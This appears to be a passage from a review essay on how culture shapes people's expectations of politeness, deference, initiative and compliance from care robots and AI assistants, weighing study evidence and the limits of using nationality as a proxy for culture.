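Politeness also varies within one language. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) summarises evidence that "please" is routine in British English, while Americans often avoid it, particularly between people of unequal power. "Please take your medicine" may therefore sound ordinary to British listeners but slightly pushy to Americans. The same could be true of "Please Give Way", one of the phrases that robot operators played to pedestrians in Singapore and Spain.

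They also cite a comparison of students' emails to university staff. British students acknowledged the difference in power by being deferential, while Australian students wrote to their lecturers as equals and stressed closeness and common ground. The emails can't show whether older Australians have similar habits, but if they do, "I'm sorry to trouble you" may be too stiff for a care robot in Sydney. A setting labelled "English" would hide such differences, as does the category of native English speakers in the Qatar experiment.

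Individuals who share a language differ a good deal too. Elsweiler and colleagues analysed 30 text conversations in which British and American participants cooked from a recipe with the help of what seemed to be an automatic assistant. Actually, a person was writing the replies. The researchers sorted the participants into four groups:

| Style | Participants | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-polite | 1 | Thanked and praised the assistant, and hinted instead of giving orders |
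| Polite and engaged | 7 | Used indirect requests, thanks and "please" |
| Engagement-seeking | 6 | Asked many questions, with some thanks |
| Hyper-efficient | 16 | Wrote things like "next", with little softening |

The hyper-polite participant never wrote "please", so counting that word would not have identified the politest person in the study. More than half of the participants were hyper-efficient, but they may not have wanted the assistant to be equally curt, since people in other studies have rated polite systems as more trustworthy and acceptable.

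### Robots and assistants that use language models

The robots in the three cross-cultural comparisons used fixed phrases or a hidden operator. A language model can word the same reminder in many ways and adjust to the person, which makes it easier to vary politeness but harder to predict what a patient will hear.

Elsweiler and colleagues tested how a user's politeness affects an assistant's answers. They ran 18,000 simulated cooking conversations using three open-weight language models. In each conversation, one model played a user with one of five levels of politeness and another played the assistant. Engagement-seeking users got replies up to 90% longer than hyper-efficient users did, with up to 38% more pieces of information. However, the engagement-seeking users had to read more text for each useful fact.

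If real assistants behave the same way, people from a group that tends to speak tersely could learn less from a medicine robot than people who chat with it. The simulation doesn't establish this, because it involved no human users and its engagement-seeking style consists largely of asking questions, which should draw out more information. Designers can still guard against the problem by including the dose and any warnings in every reminder, however brusque the patient is.

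Language models also have to recognise indirect requests. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use the preceding conversation to work out what a Korean speaker meant. Someone who tells a care robot "My mouth is dry" may be asking for water or describing a side effect that the robot should report, and the robot has to decide which before it can choose a polite answer.

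Producing good Korean is a separate task, because respect is expressed in several parts of a sentence. *The Use of the Honorific Suffix -si- for Non-human Subjects* (Yoon, 2025) lists forms of address, sentence endings, special honorific words and the suffix *-si-*, which shows respect for the subject of the sentence. In principle, that subject should be a person, but staff in shops and cafés who want to sound extremely polite often use the suffix for things, such as a customer's coffee. Many Koreans regard this as a mistake. A model trained on the speech of service staff might copy this usage and add *-si-* when telling a patient that their tablets are ready.

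## Giving advice, taking initiative and leaving the decision to the person

A care robot that asks "Would you mind taking your medicine now?" leaves the decision to the patient only if it lets her refuse. If it keeps apologising and asking until she gives in, it is pressuring her despite its polite wording.

| | Accepts a refusal | Keeps pressing |
|---|---|---|
| **Polite wording** | "Would you mind taking your tablet?", once | "I'm so sorry to ask again, but would you mind?", every two minutes |
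| **Blunt wording** | "Tablet time. Take it or leave it.", once | "Take your tablet.", every two minutes |

A robot shows deference only if it accepts a refusal. Experiments that vary only the robot's wording can't show whether people want it to accept one.

People can also give way to a robot by following its advice or accepting a choice it makes for them, which researchers usually call compliance. A robot that accepts every refusal is fully deferential, but it can still get high compliance if people trust it enough that they seldom refuse.

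### When people follow a robot's advice

*When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010), the largest experiment on culture and compliance, measured how much American and Chinese participants changed their decisions after a robot made recommendations. The robot looked like a machine and gave its advice either implicitly or explicitly. Lim and colleagues list the sample as 320 people in 160 teams, half in each country, with an average age of about 21.

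People were more likely to follow the advice when its style fitted their culture. Compared with the explicit style, the implicit style changed Chinese participants' decisions more than it changed Americans'. This is better evidence than a rating of how much people like a robot, because it is based on what participants did. The estimate is also fairly precise for this field. If half the teams in each country received each style, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the countries extends about 0.6 standard deviations either way, or less if team-mates decided independently.

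The Chinese participants had more negative attitudes to robots than the Americans and relied less on the robot's advice. In Rau's earlier experiment, however, Chinese participants liked the robots more than Germans did. Both results could be right, since Americans and Germans may also differ, but together they rule out any simple claim that Chinese people like robots.

*Responsiveness to robots* (Wang, Robinson and colleagues, 2009), an earlier experiment by the same group, tested only Chinese participants. They responded more to a robot that communicated implicitly, and there was some evidence that they responded more when they thought of the robot as a member of their own group. Without a second country for comparison, the experiment can't show that either effect is stronger in China than elsewhere.

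Eloquence may matter in a similar way. Lim and colleagues describe an experiment by Andrist and colleagues that used small Lego robots with 48 Lebanese and 48 American participants. The Lebanese were more likely than the Americans to comply with a robot that spoke persuasively, while the Americans were more likely to comply with one that knew a lot but spoke plainly.

*A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (2018) takes such findings as a sign that people trust a robot more when it shares their conventions. Other possible explanations are that people understand familiar wording better or find it harder to refuse.

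Higher compliance helps people only if the advice is good. Suppose a robot gives 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and a more familiar style raises the share people follow from 60% to 80%. They follow 72 good recommendations instead of 54, but also 8 bad ones instead of 6. If one of the two extra bad ones is a double dose of a heart drug, the change could do more harm than good. A better test would measure separately how often people follow good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

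The same technique can also serve the robot's owner at the user's expense. *A Machiavellian robot in the wild*, a study from the University of Manitoba, examines whether a robot can exploit the culture of passers-by to get more help from them.

### When an assistant makes the choice

*Relational vs. group self-construal* (Evers, Maldonado and colleagues, 2008) studied whether people accept choices that an assistant makes for them. The participants were 67 Americans and 68 Chinese, with an average age of about 23. The assistant was either a human or a robot, presented as either a strong or a weak member of the participant's own group.

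Americans reported more trust in both the human and robot assistants and more compliance with them. Chinese participants reported a stronger sense of control. They were also more comfortable than the Americans when the assistant was a strong member of their group.

The human assistant is the most useful part of Evers and colleagues' design. Chinese participants complied less with the human as well as the robot, so the difference probably reflects how people treat assistants, or how they answer questions about them, rather than distrust of machines. The experiment had about 17 people in each of eight combinations of country, assistant and group, so it gives little information about how these factors interact.

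### How much initiative people want

A robot can also act before anyone asks it to. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, cite a comparison of the United States and China as an experiment in which some participants preferred autonomous, proactive robots and others expected passive ones. The work they cite, by Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots’ Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, was an online survey, and no participant met a proactive or a passive robot. Instead, 301 Americans and 435 Chinese people read about 15 household situations and rated what a robot should do, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are average ratings from four of them:

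| Situation | Robot's action | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks payment details for a grocery order | Asks the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Finds them in the purchase history | 3.72 | 4.47 |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupts to tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Does nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| A fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Goes straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
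| | Knocks first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Someone walks towards it on the wrong side of a hallway | Moves aside for them | 5.61 | 4.64 |
| | Keeps to its own side | 2.65 | 3.34 |

Chinese participants were more open to robots taking initiative with the groceries, but Americans wanted robots to take more initiative when someone was in danger. The allergy and bathroom results don't fit Li and colleagues' conclusion that Chinese people in general see robots as more autonomous and freer to make decisions.

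The two groups differed most on whether the robot should do nothing about an allergy. The Chinese participants were close to neutral on this, scoring 4.21 where 4 is the neutral point. Li and colleagues suggest that people in Asia take food allergies less seriously because such allergies are less common there. If so, the gap reflects different beliefs about the danger rather than different views about robots. Both groups thought the robot should tell only the owner.

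Chinese participants may have avoided strong answers, as in Joosse and colleagues' survey, but that wouldn't explain why they rated knocking above going straight in when Americans did the opposite. The groups also differed in age, averaging 41 in the United States and 31 in China.

The situation often mattered more than the country. The type of emergency (a fire or a burst pipe) explained about 10% of the variation in ratings for the robot going straight in, and country explained about 4%. Who was asking also mattered to Chinese participants. They wanted the robot to be tactful when its owner or a friend asked it to judge an outfit, but honest when a stranger did. Americans preferred honesty whoever asked.

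#### Caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile

Londoño and colleagues' own study compares acceptance of care robots, which is different from deference. They showed videos of four robots to 152 healthcare workers in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. The robots delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, monitored vital signs or helped people walk.

Average overall ratings were 5.5 to 6.1 out of 7 in the United States and 6.1 to 6.6 in Mexico and Chile. Yet the Latin American participants reported weaker intentions to use the robots, averaging 3.5 to 3.8, compared with 4.3 to 4.9 in the United States. The questions covered the next 12 or 24 months, so people may simply have doubted that their hospital would buy one in that time. Country and language together accounted for no more than 5% of the variation on any scale with a reported effect size.

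In their written answers, participants in both groups wanted people to supervise the robots, and many stressed that caregivers should remain responsible for decisions about patients' health. Americans wrote more about liability and regulation, while Mexicans and Chileans wrote more about relationships and adapting robots to local conditions. These were caregivers' views, and patients might disagree about when help becomes interference.

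#### How much influence people want AI to have

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people about imagined AI systems for purposes such as running a home or managing health. On a scale from 1 to 5, European Americans rated the importance of controlling the AI at 4.21 on average, African Americans at 4.08 and Chinese participants at 3.72. Chinese participants gave the highest average rating to the importance of feeling connected to the AI, at 3.81, followed by African Americans at 3.13 and European Americans at 2.61.

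Participants also chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. The published averages convert directly into percentages:

| Preferred an AI that | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Acts with spontaneity | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| Interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The question about whose terms apply comes closest to measuring deference, and the gap of 32 points is too large to blame on chance. Random answers also can't explain why 76% wanted autonomy, because people who pick at random choose each option half the time. A third of the Chinese participants failed the attention checks, but Ge and colleagues excluded them and got the same results when they put them back in.

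The full list of nine pairs also covered whether AI should have feelings, a body or a need for care, so a high total doesn't necessarily mean that someone wants AI to influence their decisions. People can also like the idea of an autonomous AI and still want control over it. Chinese participants rated control above the middle of the scale, and in Li's survey they preferred a robot that asked for payment details to one that looked them up.

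Attitudes also differ within East Asia. Lim and colleagues cite research in which Japanese participants tended to grant humanoid robots more autonomy than Koreans or Americans did. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, propose that traditions such as Shinto, which attribute spirits to objects, make machines easier to accept, while Western traditions set humans apart. They acknowledge that direct comparisons of East and West have produced conflicting results. They also cite evidence that people mind algorithms less when they can modify them. Letting users adjust a robot's suggestions may therefore be more useful than guessing from their religion how much initiative they want it to take.

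Asking people to rank robots would measure how much initiative they want a robot to take more directly than asking about their ideal AI. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), participants saw and then ranked four versions of the same household robot: fully autonomous, programmed by its user, steered remotely by someone else, and controlled by the user. Researchers could repeat this in several countries, ideally with people who had lived with each version for a week.

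### Should robots defer more where people value hierarchy?

A designer might argue from these differences that robots should be more deferential in some countries than in others. The argument needs four premises:

1. People in some societies value hierarchy more than people in others.
2. In those societies, people of lower rank give way to people of higher rank.
3. A robot ranks below everyone it deals with.
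4. People are better off when a robot gives them the deference they expect.

Hofstede's country scores support the claim that societies differ. China scores about twice as high as the United States on power distance, a measure of how far people accept unequal power. Evers and colleagues' results also partly fit the argument, since an assistant is a subordinate and the Chinese participants complied less with assistants and felt more in control of them.

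Other results suggest that Chinese people expect less deference from robots than Americans do. Chinese participants were less keen for a robot to move aside in a hallway, and more willing to let an AI set the terms. These studies aren't conclusive, because none of them measured how much each participant valued hierarchy, but they give designers no good reason to make robots more deferential in China.

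The claim that a robot ranks below everyone is the weakest part of the argument. A robot that looks after a six-year-old acts for her parents, and in a hierarchical family they may expect it to insist when she refuses to hold its hand near a road. A robot that brings an adult his prescription may carry some of his doctor's authority. In these cases, people who value hierarchy have a reason to want the robot to defer less. Lim and colleagues also describe a small online comparison of 30 Kazakhstanis and 30 Americans. Expectations that a robot should seem adult and male apparently mattered more to the Kazakhstanis, who may therefore not have been picturing a servant.

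A robot ranks below a doctor, but deferring to the doctor can be dangerous. If a doctor mistakenly orders ten times the usual dose, a junior nurse in a strict hierarchy might be afraid to object. A robot that copied local manners would also keep quiet, even though objecting could have saved the patient.

People may not be better off with the deference they prefer. A man may enjoy a robot that never contradicts him and still be harmed when it lets him take his tablets twice. In a household, the person whose preference counts may also be the one with the most power. A robot that always gives way to a grandfather may have to ignore his daughter-in-law, who provides most of his care and knows that he has already had his tablets.

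Despite these objections, hierarchy may still affect how a robot should disagree with someone, though it shouldn't determine whether the robot speaks up at all. For example, the robot could query the dose with the doctor in private and use the doctor's title. In Li's survey, participants in both countries similarly wanted the robot to tell only the host about an allergy.

### When someone doesn't want a fall reported

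In a hypothetical case, an 84-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner lives alone with a care robot. She falls in the kitchen, hits her head on the worktop and gets up. She tells the robot not to report it because she is afraid her son will move her to a nursing home.

The robot should still call a nurse or an emergency service. A blow to the head can cause slow bleeding in someone who takes blood thinners, and she may feel well for hours before she collapses. The injury could also affect her judgement, and the robot can't reliably tell whether it has.

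A simple calculation shows how much culture could change the answer. Let p be the chance of a serious injury, h the harm if nobody finds it in time, and c the cost to her of an unwanted call. The call is worthwhile when

p × h > c, or p > c / h

Suppose a woman has fallen and refuses help, and leaving a serious injury untreated would be 200 times as bad as an unwanted call for help. The robot should call whenever the chance of serious injury is above 0.5%. If she grew up where it is deeply shameful for strangers to see her on the floor, the call might be four times as bad for her, which raises the threshold to 2%. If her doctor has put the risk after a blow to the head at 5%, the robot should call in either case. But if she slid off the sofa onto a thick rug and the risk is 0.1%, it should accept her refusal. The numbers are invented, but they show how culture can matter in minor cases without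 changing what the robot does in serious ones.

The call doesn't take away her right as an adult to refuse medical help, because she can still tell the nurse that she doesn't want to be examined. The nurse can then ask questions, explain the risk and judge whether she is confused. Involving the nurse also fits the view of the caregivers in Londoño and colleagues' study, who wanted people to stay responsible for decisions about health.

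Her fear of the nursing home should count for more than it does in the calculation. If the robot tells her son about every stumble, she may hide her falls or unplug it, and then nobody will know when she is badly hurt. So the list of events it reports against her wishes should be short, and she should agree to it before the robot comes into her home. If she doesn't accept the list, she can turn the robot down and arrange other help. When the robot does call someone, it should tell her, and it doesn't have to tell her son.

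Li and colleagues asked whether a robot that had witnessed an accident should give evidence to an investigator. Participants generally preferred that it do so only on its owner's instruction (5.40) rather than always tell the truth (4.71). A designer who relied on surveys alone might therefore have the robot stay silent. That may be a reasonable wish when the owner could be blamed for a damaged car, but it is a poor guide to what a robot should do when someone has a head injury.

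Most of what the robot does around such events can still vary from person to person:

| Situation | Can vary with the person and her culture | Should be the same everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Serious fall | How the robot words the news, and which relatives it tells | It calls someone who can give medical help, and tells her |
| Medicine | The wording and number of reminders, and who else hears them | It never changes a dose, or presents a necessary one as optional |
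| Fire while she is in the bathroom | Whether it knocks and says who it is as it enters | It doesn't wait for an answer before it warns her |
| Everyday choices, such as meals | Whether it suggests, waits for a request or decides for her | She can overrule it |
| "Stop" | How it acknowledges the command | It stops moving at once |

If someone shouts "stop" after a fall as the robot rolls towards her, the robot has to halt, because it could knock her over. But the command should stop only its wheels and arms. If it also cancelled the call to the nurse, she could cut off help by accident because she was frightened.

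## Whether nationality explains the differences

Most of the comparisons so far sorted people by country and treated the differences between them as cultural. The reasoning usually runs like this:

1. Samples of people from two countries respond differently to a robot.
2. The two countries have different cultures.
3. Culture therefore caused the difference.

Designers who act on such a result use a person's nationality to guess what that person wants. This guess can be wrong for several reasons. The samples may only seem to differ because people in different countries use rating scales in different ways. Countries also vary in wealth, laws and experience with robots, any of which could explain the gap instead of culture. And even if culture does explain the gap between two averages, an average may be a poor guide to what one person wants.

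### Country as a stand-in for culture

Researchers studying culture and social robots most commonly use participants' nationality as a proxy for culture, according to a March 2026 scoping review of 95 papers from 2007 to 2023. A minority of studies grouped people by religion, continent or Hofstede's scores.

The reviewers admit that using nationality to represent culture oversimplifies it, but they defend the practice because nationality is easy to record and other teams can select participants in the same way. Each country also has its own schools, news media and laws, which influence what people expect from robots. These are good reasons to record nationality, but nationality alone doesn't show which of those influences produced a particular difference.

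Nationality can also be a poor guide to participants' cultural background. One experiment in the review found no clear sign that Japanese and German participants preferred different manners in a robot, but the researchers had recruited the Japanese participants at a spring school in Germany, and these participants were used to German life. Another found that older Israelis and Austrians reacted similarly to a small humanoid, possibly because many of the Israelis had German or Austrian ancestry. In both cases, the two national groups may have had much of their culture in common. A Thai study, by contrast, found differences within one nationality, between Thais of Chinese ancestry and other Thais.

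Mansouri and Taylor (2023) point out in *Does Cultural Robotics Need Culture?* that most study participants in this field are university students. Students in two countries may be more alike than their grandparents are, which would hide a cultural difference. If one university is expensive and the other is free, the samples may differ in social class, which could be mistaken for a difference in culture.

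### A cleaning robot in Germany and Japan

Many people believe that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots, and some researchers attribute this to Shinto. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, tested attitudes to an ordinary public robot with an online survey of 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan. The two samples were similar in age and sex. Everyone saw the same picture of a cleaning robot about a metre tall, read a description of an encounter with it and answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. These are some of the averages:

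| Measure | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of cleaning robots in their city | 5.74 | 5.44 |
| Trust | 5.25 | 5.00 |
| Social norms in favour of such robots | 5.04 | 5.04 |
| Enjoyment | 4.81 | 5.07 |
| Fear | 2.21 | 2.77 |
| Physical threat | 2.52 | 3.27 |

The Germans and the Japanese both largely accepted the robot, but the Japanese accepted it slightly less and found it more threatening. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in acceptance runs from almost zero to about 0.6 points, with the Germans higher, so the Japanese are very unlikely to like this robot much more than the Germans do.

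The acceptance gap is small, at about 0.22 standard deviations. If the answers follow bell curves, the two groups overlap by about 91%. The gap is only just significant (p = .045), and Zeng and colleagues compared the countries on 21 measures, so about one would cross the .05 threshold by chance even if the countries did not differ. The difference in physical threat is larger, at about 0.48 standard deviations, and more clearly significant (p < .001).

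Of the 21 measures, social norms probably come closest to what people mean by culture, and the German and Japanese averages were identical. The measure covers only norms about public robots, so the result doesn't show that Germans and Japanese have similar norms in general. But a difference in perceived social approval of these robots can't explain why the Japanese felt more threatened.

Other comparisons involving Japan give conflicting results. Zeng and colleagues cite *Can('t) Wait to Have a Robot at Home?*, by Bernotat and Eyssel, as an earlier study in which Japanese participants accepted robots less than Germans did. Several studies in the scoping review found more positive attitudes in Japan than elsewhere, while others found that Americans liked robots more. The popular belief may still be true of some humanoid and companion robots, even if it is not true of cleaning machines. However,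 in one of the studies in which Americans liked robots more, the Japanese were more comfortable when a robot had few human features.

### Answering habits and translated questions

Part of the German–Japanese difference may come from response style, the way people use a rating scale. Some people readily choose 1 or 7, while others with the same opinion choose 3 or 5. The Japanese averages were closer to the middle of the scale on 17 of the 20 attitude measures, and Japanese answers varied less on 18 of them. Both patterns would appear if the Japanese participants tended to avoid strong answers.

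A simple calculation shows how much this habit could explain. Suppose every German had given a more moderate answer, about 17% closer to the midpoint of 4:

new answer = 4 + 0.83 × (old answer − 4)

The average German acceptance score would fall from 5.74 to 5.44, and the standard deviation from 1.52 to 1.26. The Japanese figures are 5.44 and 1.25, so response style alone could produce the whole gap in acceptance. The same change would raise the German score for physical threat from 2.52 to only about 2.78, a third of the way to the Japanese 3.27, so something else would have to account for the rest of that gap.

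If the Japanese liked the robot less, they would also give it lower scores for trust and higher scores for threat. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for favourable qualities that both groups rated below the midpoint, where avoiding strong answers should raise the Japanese scores and liking the robot less should lower them. The Japanese did score slightly higher on the robot's warmth (3.41 against 3.31) and on wanting it to have human-like features (3.55 against 3.34), but both gaps could easily be due to chance. Neither explanation accounts for their higher enjoyment. The data therefore can't settle the question, but correcting the acceptance scores for response style would only bring the Japanese level with the Germans, not above them.

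The same habit may also have affected the Chinese ratings of household robots and of a robot joining a family.

#### When the same question means different things

Translation can create a difference even when both groups use the scale in the same way. A person's answer to a question is roughly

answer = τ + λ × attitude

where τ is the answer of someone with a neutral attitude, and λ is how much the answer changes as the attitude changes. Researchers can compare two countries' averages only if τ and λ are the same in both languages. Suppose the word for "threat" covers mild unease in one language and only serious danger in the other. People who feel equally uneasy would then give a higher answer in the first language, and the average would be higher there even though nobody felt more threatened.

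Zeng and colleagues used existing bilingual questions where they could, and native speakers translated the others into the second language and back. The researchers also checked whether the questions in each scale produced consistent answers. On a measure where 1 is perfect consistency, the enjoyment questions scored .68 in German and .80 in Japanese. But a scale can be highly consistent in both languages and still have a higher τ in one.

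A test of measurement invariance checks whether people with the same overall attitude answer each question the same way in both languages. Zeng and colleagues report no such test. The test needs several questions about the same attitude, so they could not have run it on physical threat, which they measured with just one. One of their clearest national differences therefore depends on a single translated question.

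#### Methods that avoid rating scales

In *The Influence Of Demographic Variation On The Perception Of Industrial Robot Movements*, Hostettler (2024) showed 930 people pairs of robot arm videos online and asked which movement they preferred, with no middle option. Most people preferred smooth movement to nervous movement, and an approach from the side to one straight towards them. These preferences hardly varied with education, experience of robots or location, which Hostettler used as a proxy for culture. Only age and gender made a difference, which was slight and limited to the choice between fast and slow movement.

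This is some of the best evidence that people in different places can want the same thing from a robot, because the sample is large and the question is simple. But the arm was on a screen and couldn't hit anyone. The question also leaves little room for cultural differences to show if almost everyone dislikes a jerky robot. How close a robot should stand has no such obvious answer.

Implicit tests, which infer attitudes from how people respond to a task instead of asking for an opinion, are another option. One study in the scoping review found that Japanese participants were more positive about robots than Dutch participants on a questionnaire, but found no evidence of a difference on an implicit test. The reviewers suggest that culture may influence people mainly when a question makes them think about their attitudes. The implicit test may also have been too imprecise to detect a real difference,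 and researchers have not agreed on a standard implicit test of attitudes to robots.

The Arab–German experiment by Eresha and colleagues was small, but unlike most of the larger surveys, it measured distance in centimetres, which avoids the problems of rating scales altogether.

### What else differs between countries

Even a real difference between two countries might not be cultural. In *Culture Is Not What You Think It Is*, Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri (2021) object that nationality doesn't separate culture from politics and economics. A German may feel safer near a cleaning robot because she trusts the inspectors who approved it, or because she has walked past one at her railway station every day for a year.

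In a study of two countries, any difference between them could explain the result equally well, whether it is religion, average income or the number of robots in shopping centres. Testing 10,000 people instead of 100 would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't rule out any of these explanations. To separate them, researchers need more countries, or people who share some of these influences but not others. The 42-country survey of distances between people included enough countries to test temperature and collectivism separately, but the robot experiments on distance covered only two or three groups each.

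With so few countries, it is also easy to find a cultural explanation after seeing the result. Argentinians supposedly belong to a higher-contact culture than Americans, yet the two groups rated a robot's distance from a family similarly. The scoping review suggests that this may be because Argentina is individualistic by Latin American standards. It also describes China as a contact culture, although Hall put Asia in the low-contact group. Researchers who can choose between individualism and contact as explanations, and can reclassify countries, can explain almost any result. Predicting results in advance is a better test. Eresha and colleagues made two such predictions, and only one came true.

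#### Differences among Arab countries

A 2021 survey of 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia compared preferences for social robots, including their roles, appearance and abilities. The Arab participants were keener on human-like robots and on specialised roles such as surgeon or pilot, while the Germans thought industrial settings more suitable. But preferences also differed among the Arab countries, and the Egyptians' preferences were closer to the Germans' than to those of the other Arabs.

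The scoping review suggests that the results differ because the internet spread earlier in Egypt than in other Arab countries, an explanation that has little to do with tradition. This is a guess made after the result, and Egypt also differs from Saudi Arabia and Jordan in many other ways. The survey itself found that attitudes to tradition and innovation did not fully account for the differences between groups.

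The result is a problem for any study that treats Arabs as one group. Mansouri and Taylor criticise Eresha and colleagues for comparing "Arab", a label that covers many nationalities, with "German", which covers one. If Egyptians and Saudis want different things from robots, the average for a mixed Arab group depends on how many of each a researcher recruits. The survey covered social robots in general rather than distance, so it can't show how far from a Nao Egyptians and Saudis would each stand.

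#### Experience with robots

The most obvious alternative to culture as an explanation is familiarity with robots. In the cleaning-robot survey, Germans reported slightly more experience with robots than the Japanese did, at 2.34 against 1.93 on a scale from 1 (never used one) to 6 (almost daily). Zeng and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate the most plausible order of cause and effect among the 21 measures. Experience came first in that order, and in both countries more experience led to greater acceptance, but only indirectly, through other attitudes.

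Part of the gap between the countries may therefore exist because German participants had used robots more. However, the method infers causes from answers people gave at one time, and its results can be wrong if something the survey did not measure affects several of those answers. For example, people who love gadgets may both seek out robots and accept them. Zeng and colleagues also specified in advance that acceptance came last in the causal order.

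The researchers conclude that acceptance depends more on usefulness, interest and anger in Germany, and on trust, surprise and fear in Japan. This contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because they kept a link only if it appeared in more than half of 5,000 repetitions of the analysis on resampled data. A link that appeared in 51% of the German repetitions and 49% of the Japanese ones would look specific to Germany. In both countries, trust and social norms had the largest positive effects when direct and indirect links were added together.

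Researchers could try to isolate the effect of culture by comparing Germans and Japanese who have used robots equally often. But if people in one country buy more robots because they value them more, their experience is partly a result of their culture, and controlling for it removes some of culture's effect too. It would be more informative to give people in both countries the same robot for a few weeks and see whether the gap closes. Even a second meeting can matter, as it did in the Japanese–Australian experiment with the android Actroid-F.

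### Measuring values instead of nationality

Researchers can also measure each participant's values directly. In *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots*, Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska (2021) asked people how strongly they held collectivist values, such as loyalty to their group. The participants then played an online game in which they threw a ball to a man or to iCub, a child-like humanoid robot. The analysis covered 57 British and 58 Chinese people.

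More collectivist people threw the ball to the robot more often, and this link was similar in both countries. The effect was modest. One more point on the collectivism scale would raise a person's chance of choosing the robot from 50% to about 54%.

Londoño and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that individual values predict the inclusion of robots better than nationality does. That is plausible, but the experiment is a weak basis for such a general claim:

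- Marchesi and colleagues report that the effect of collectivism did not depend on nationality, but they give no estimate of how much nationality itself affected the throws. A lack of interaction between the two doesn't show that nationality had no effect.
- Nationality did predict another result. At the end of the game, Chinese participants rated the robot and the man as less close to each other than British participants did.
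- The researchers discarded 43% of the throws because people had pressed the key within a tenth of a second. These people had probably made up their minds while waiting for the signal, so the discarded throws may have reflected real choices.
- Davide was white. Chinese participants may therefore have seen him as more of an outsider than British participants did, which could have affected how often they chose the robot.

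Unexpectedly, Chinese participants who were more inclined to think robots have minds threw the ball to iCub less often, while British participants showed no such pattern. Marchesi and colleagues speculate that collectivists may see a robot with a mind as a poor member of the group. If so, the same belief about robots can have different effects in different countries, and values alone don't replace nationality as an explanation.

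This evidence doesn't justify using a collectivism score to set a robot's distance, because throwing a ball to a picture of a robot is very different from letting a robot come close. The experiment is mainly useful as a model for better ones. If Eresha and colleagues had measured participants' values as well as nationality, they could have checked whether collectivist Germans also stood closer.

### Guessing one person's distance from a passport

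Suppose that culture really did cause the whole difference between the Arab and German averages. A designer would still need to know how much that helps with the next person the robot meets. Dividing the gap between the German and Arab averages, in centimetres, by the typical spread within a group gives a standardised difference, d:

d = (85.63 − 65.79) / 23.2 ≈ 0.85

If distances in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the share of the two curves that overlaps is 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a value. For a d of 0.85, the overlap is about 67%. With only 12 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.02 to 1.69, so the true overlap could be very different:

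| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised difference, d | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| Overlap between the groups | 99% | 67% | 40% |
| Chance that a random German stands farther away than a random Arab | 51% | 73% | 88% |
| Typical error when guessing without nationality | 23 cm | 25 cm | 30 cm |
| Typical error when guessing with nationality | 23 cm | 23 cm | 23 cm |

The last two rows compare two ways of guessing how far from the robot someone will stand, assuming it meets equal numbers of Arabs and Germans. A robot that doesn't know a person's nationality would guess the overall average, about 76 cm, and typically be wrong by 25 cm. A robot that does know would guess 66 or 86 cm, depending on nationality, and typically be wrong by 23 cm, so the best estimate is that knowing nationality improves the guess by about 2 cm.

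A guess based on nationality would also be in the wrong direction for many people. Each group's own spread implies that about 23% of Germans would stand closer than the average Arab, so a robot that moved back for every German would move the wrong way for them. About 16% of Arabs would stand farther away than the average German.

Even the estimate of 0.85 may be too high. With 12 people in each group, an ordinary t-test finds a significant difference only if d is at least about 0.85, and researchers are more likely to publish and cite experiments that find one. Nationality accounts for about 15% of the variation in distance in this experiment, whereas country accounted for 5% or less in the larger studies of touch, bathroom emergencies and care robots.

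Nationality is sometimes a useful guide to preferences. When people described their ideal AI, 76% of Chinese participants and 28% of European Americans preferred one with autonomy. Someone who guessed "autonomy" for every Chinese participant and the opposite for every European American would be right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Culture as a rule of thumb

The scoping review defends using culture as a rule of thumb that a robot can revise. A robot that knows only which culture someone identifies with can start with what is common in that culture, then change its behaviour if the person responds differently. On this view, a cultural guess does harm only if the robot fails to revise it when it is wrong. The review borrows an image from Umberto Eco's novel *The Name of the Rose*, in which someone who sees a shape in the distance takes it first for a body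 of some kind, then for an animal, then for a horse, and recognises the particular horse only from close up.

Critics object to starting from nationality, even for a provisional guess. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri, in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, argue that doing so ignores subcultures, hides differences within a culture and leaves out refugees and stateless people. A woman who fled Syria as a child and grew up in Sweden might fit neither country's average, and a stateless person has no nationality on which to base a guess. *Can Current Methods in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Make Robots Culturally Robust?* describes research on culturally diverse robots as "overwhelmed by cultural stereotypes".

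The review replies that Mansouri expects too fixed a definition of culture and risks concluding that the field isn't needed. But Mansouri and Taylor conclude that roboticists should keep the concept of culture. They argue that it has several useful meanings, and that the right one depends on the robot's job. If a robot gives directions in a shopping centre, roboticists may only need to treat culture as a pattern of behaviour, such as how far apart people stand. If it works beside the same people for years, they need to treat culture as something the robot and those people create together, because the group will develop habits that no national average could predict.

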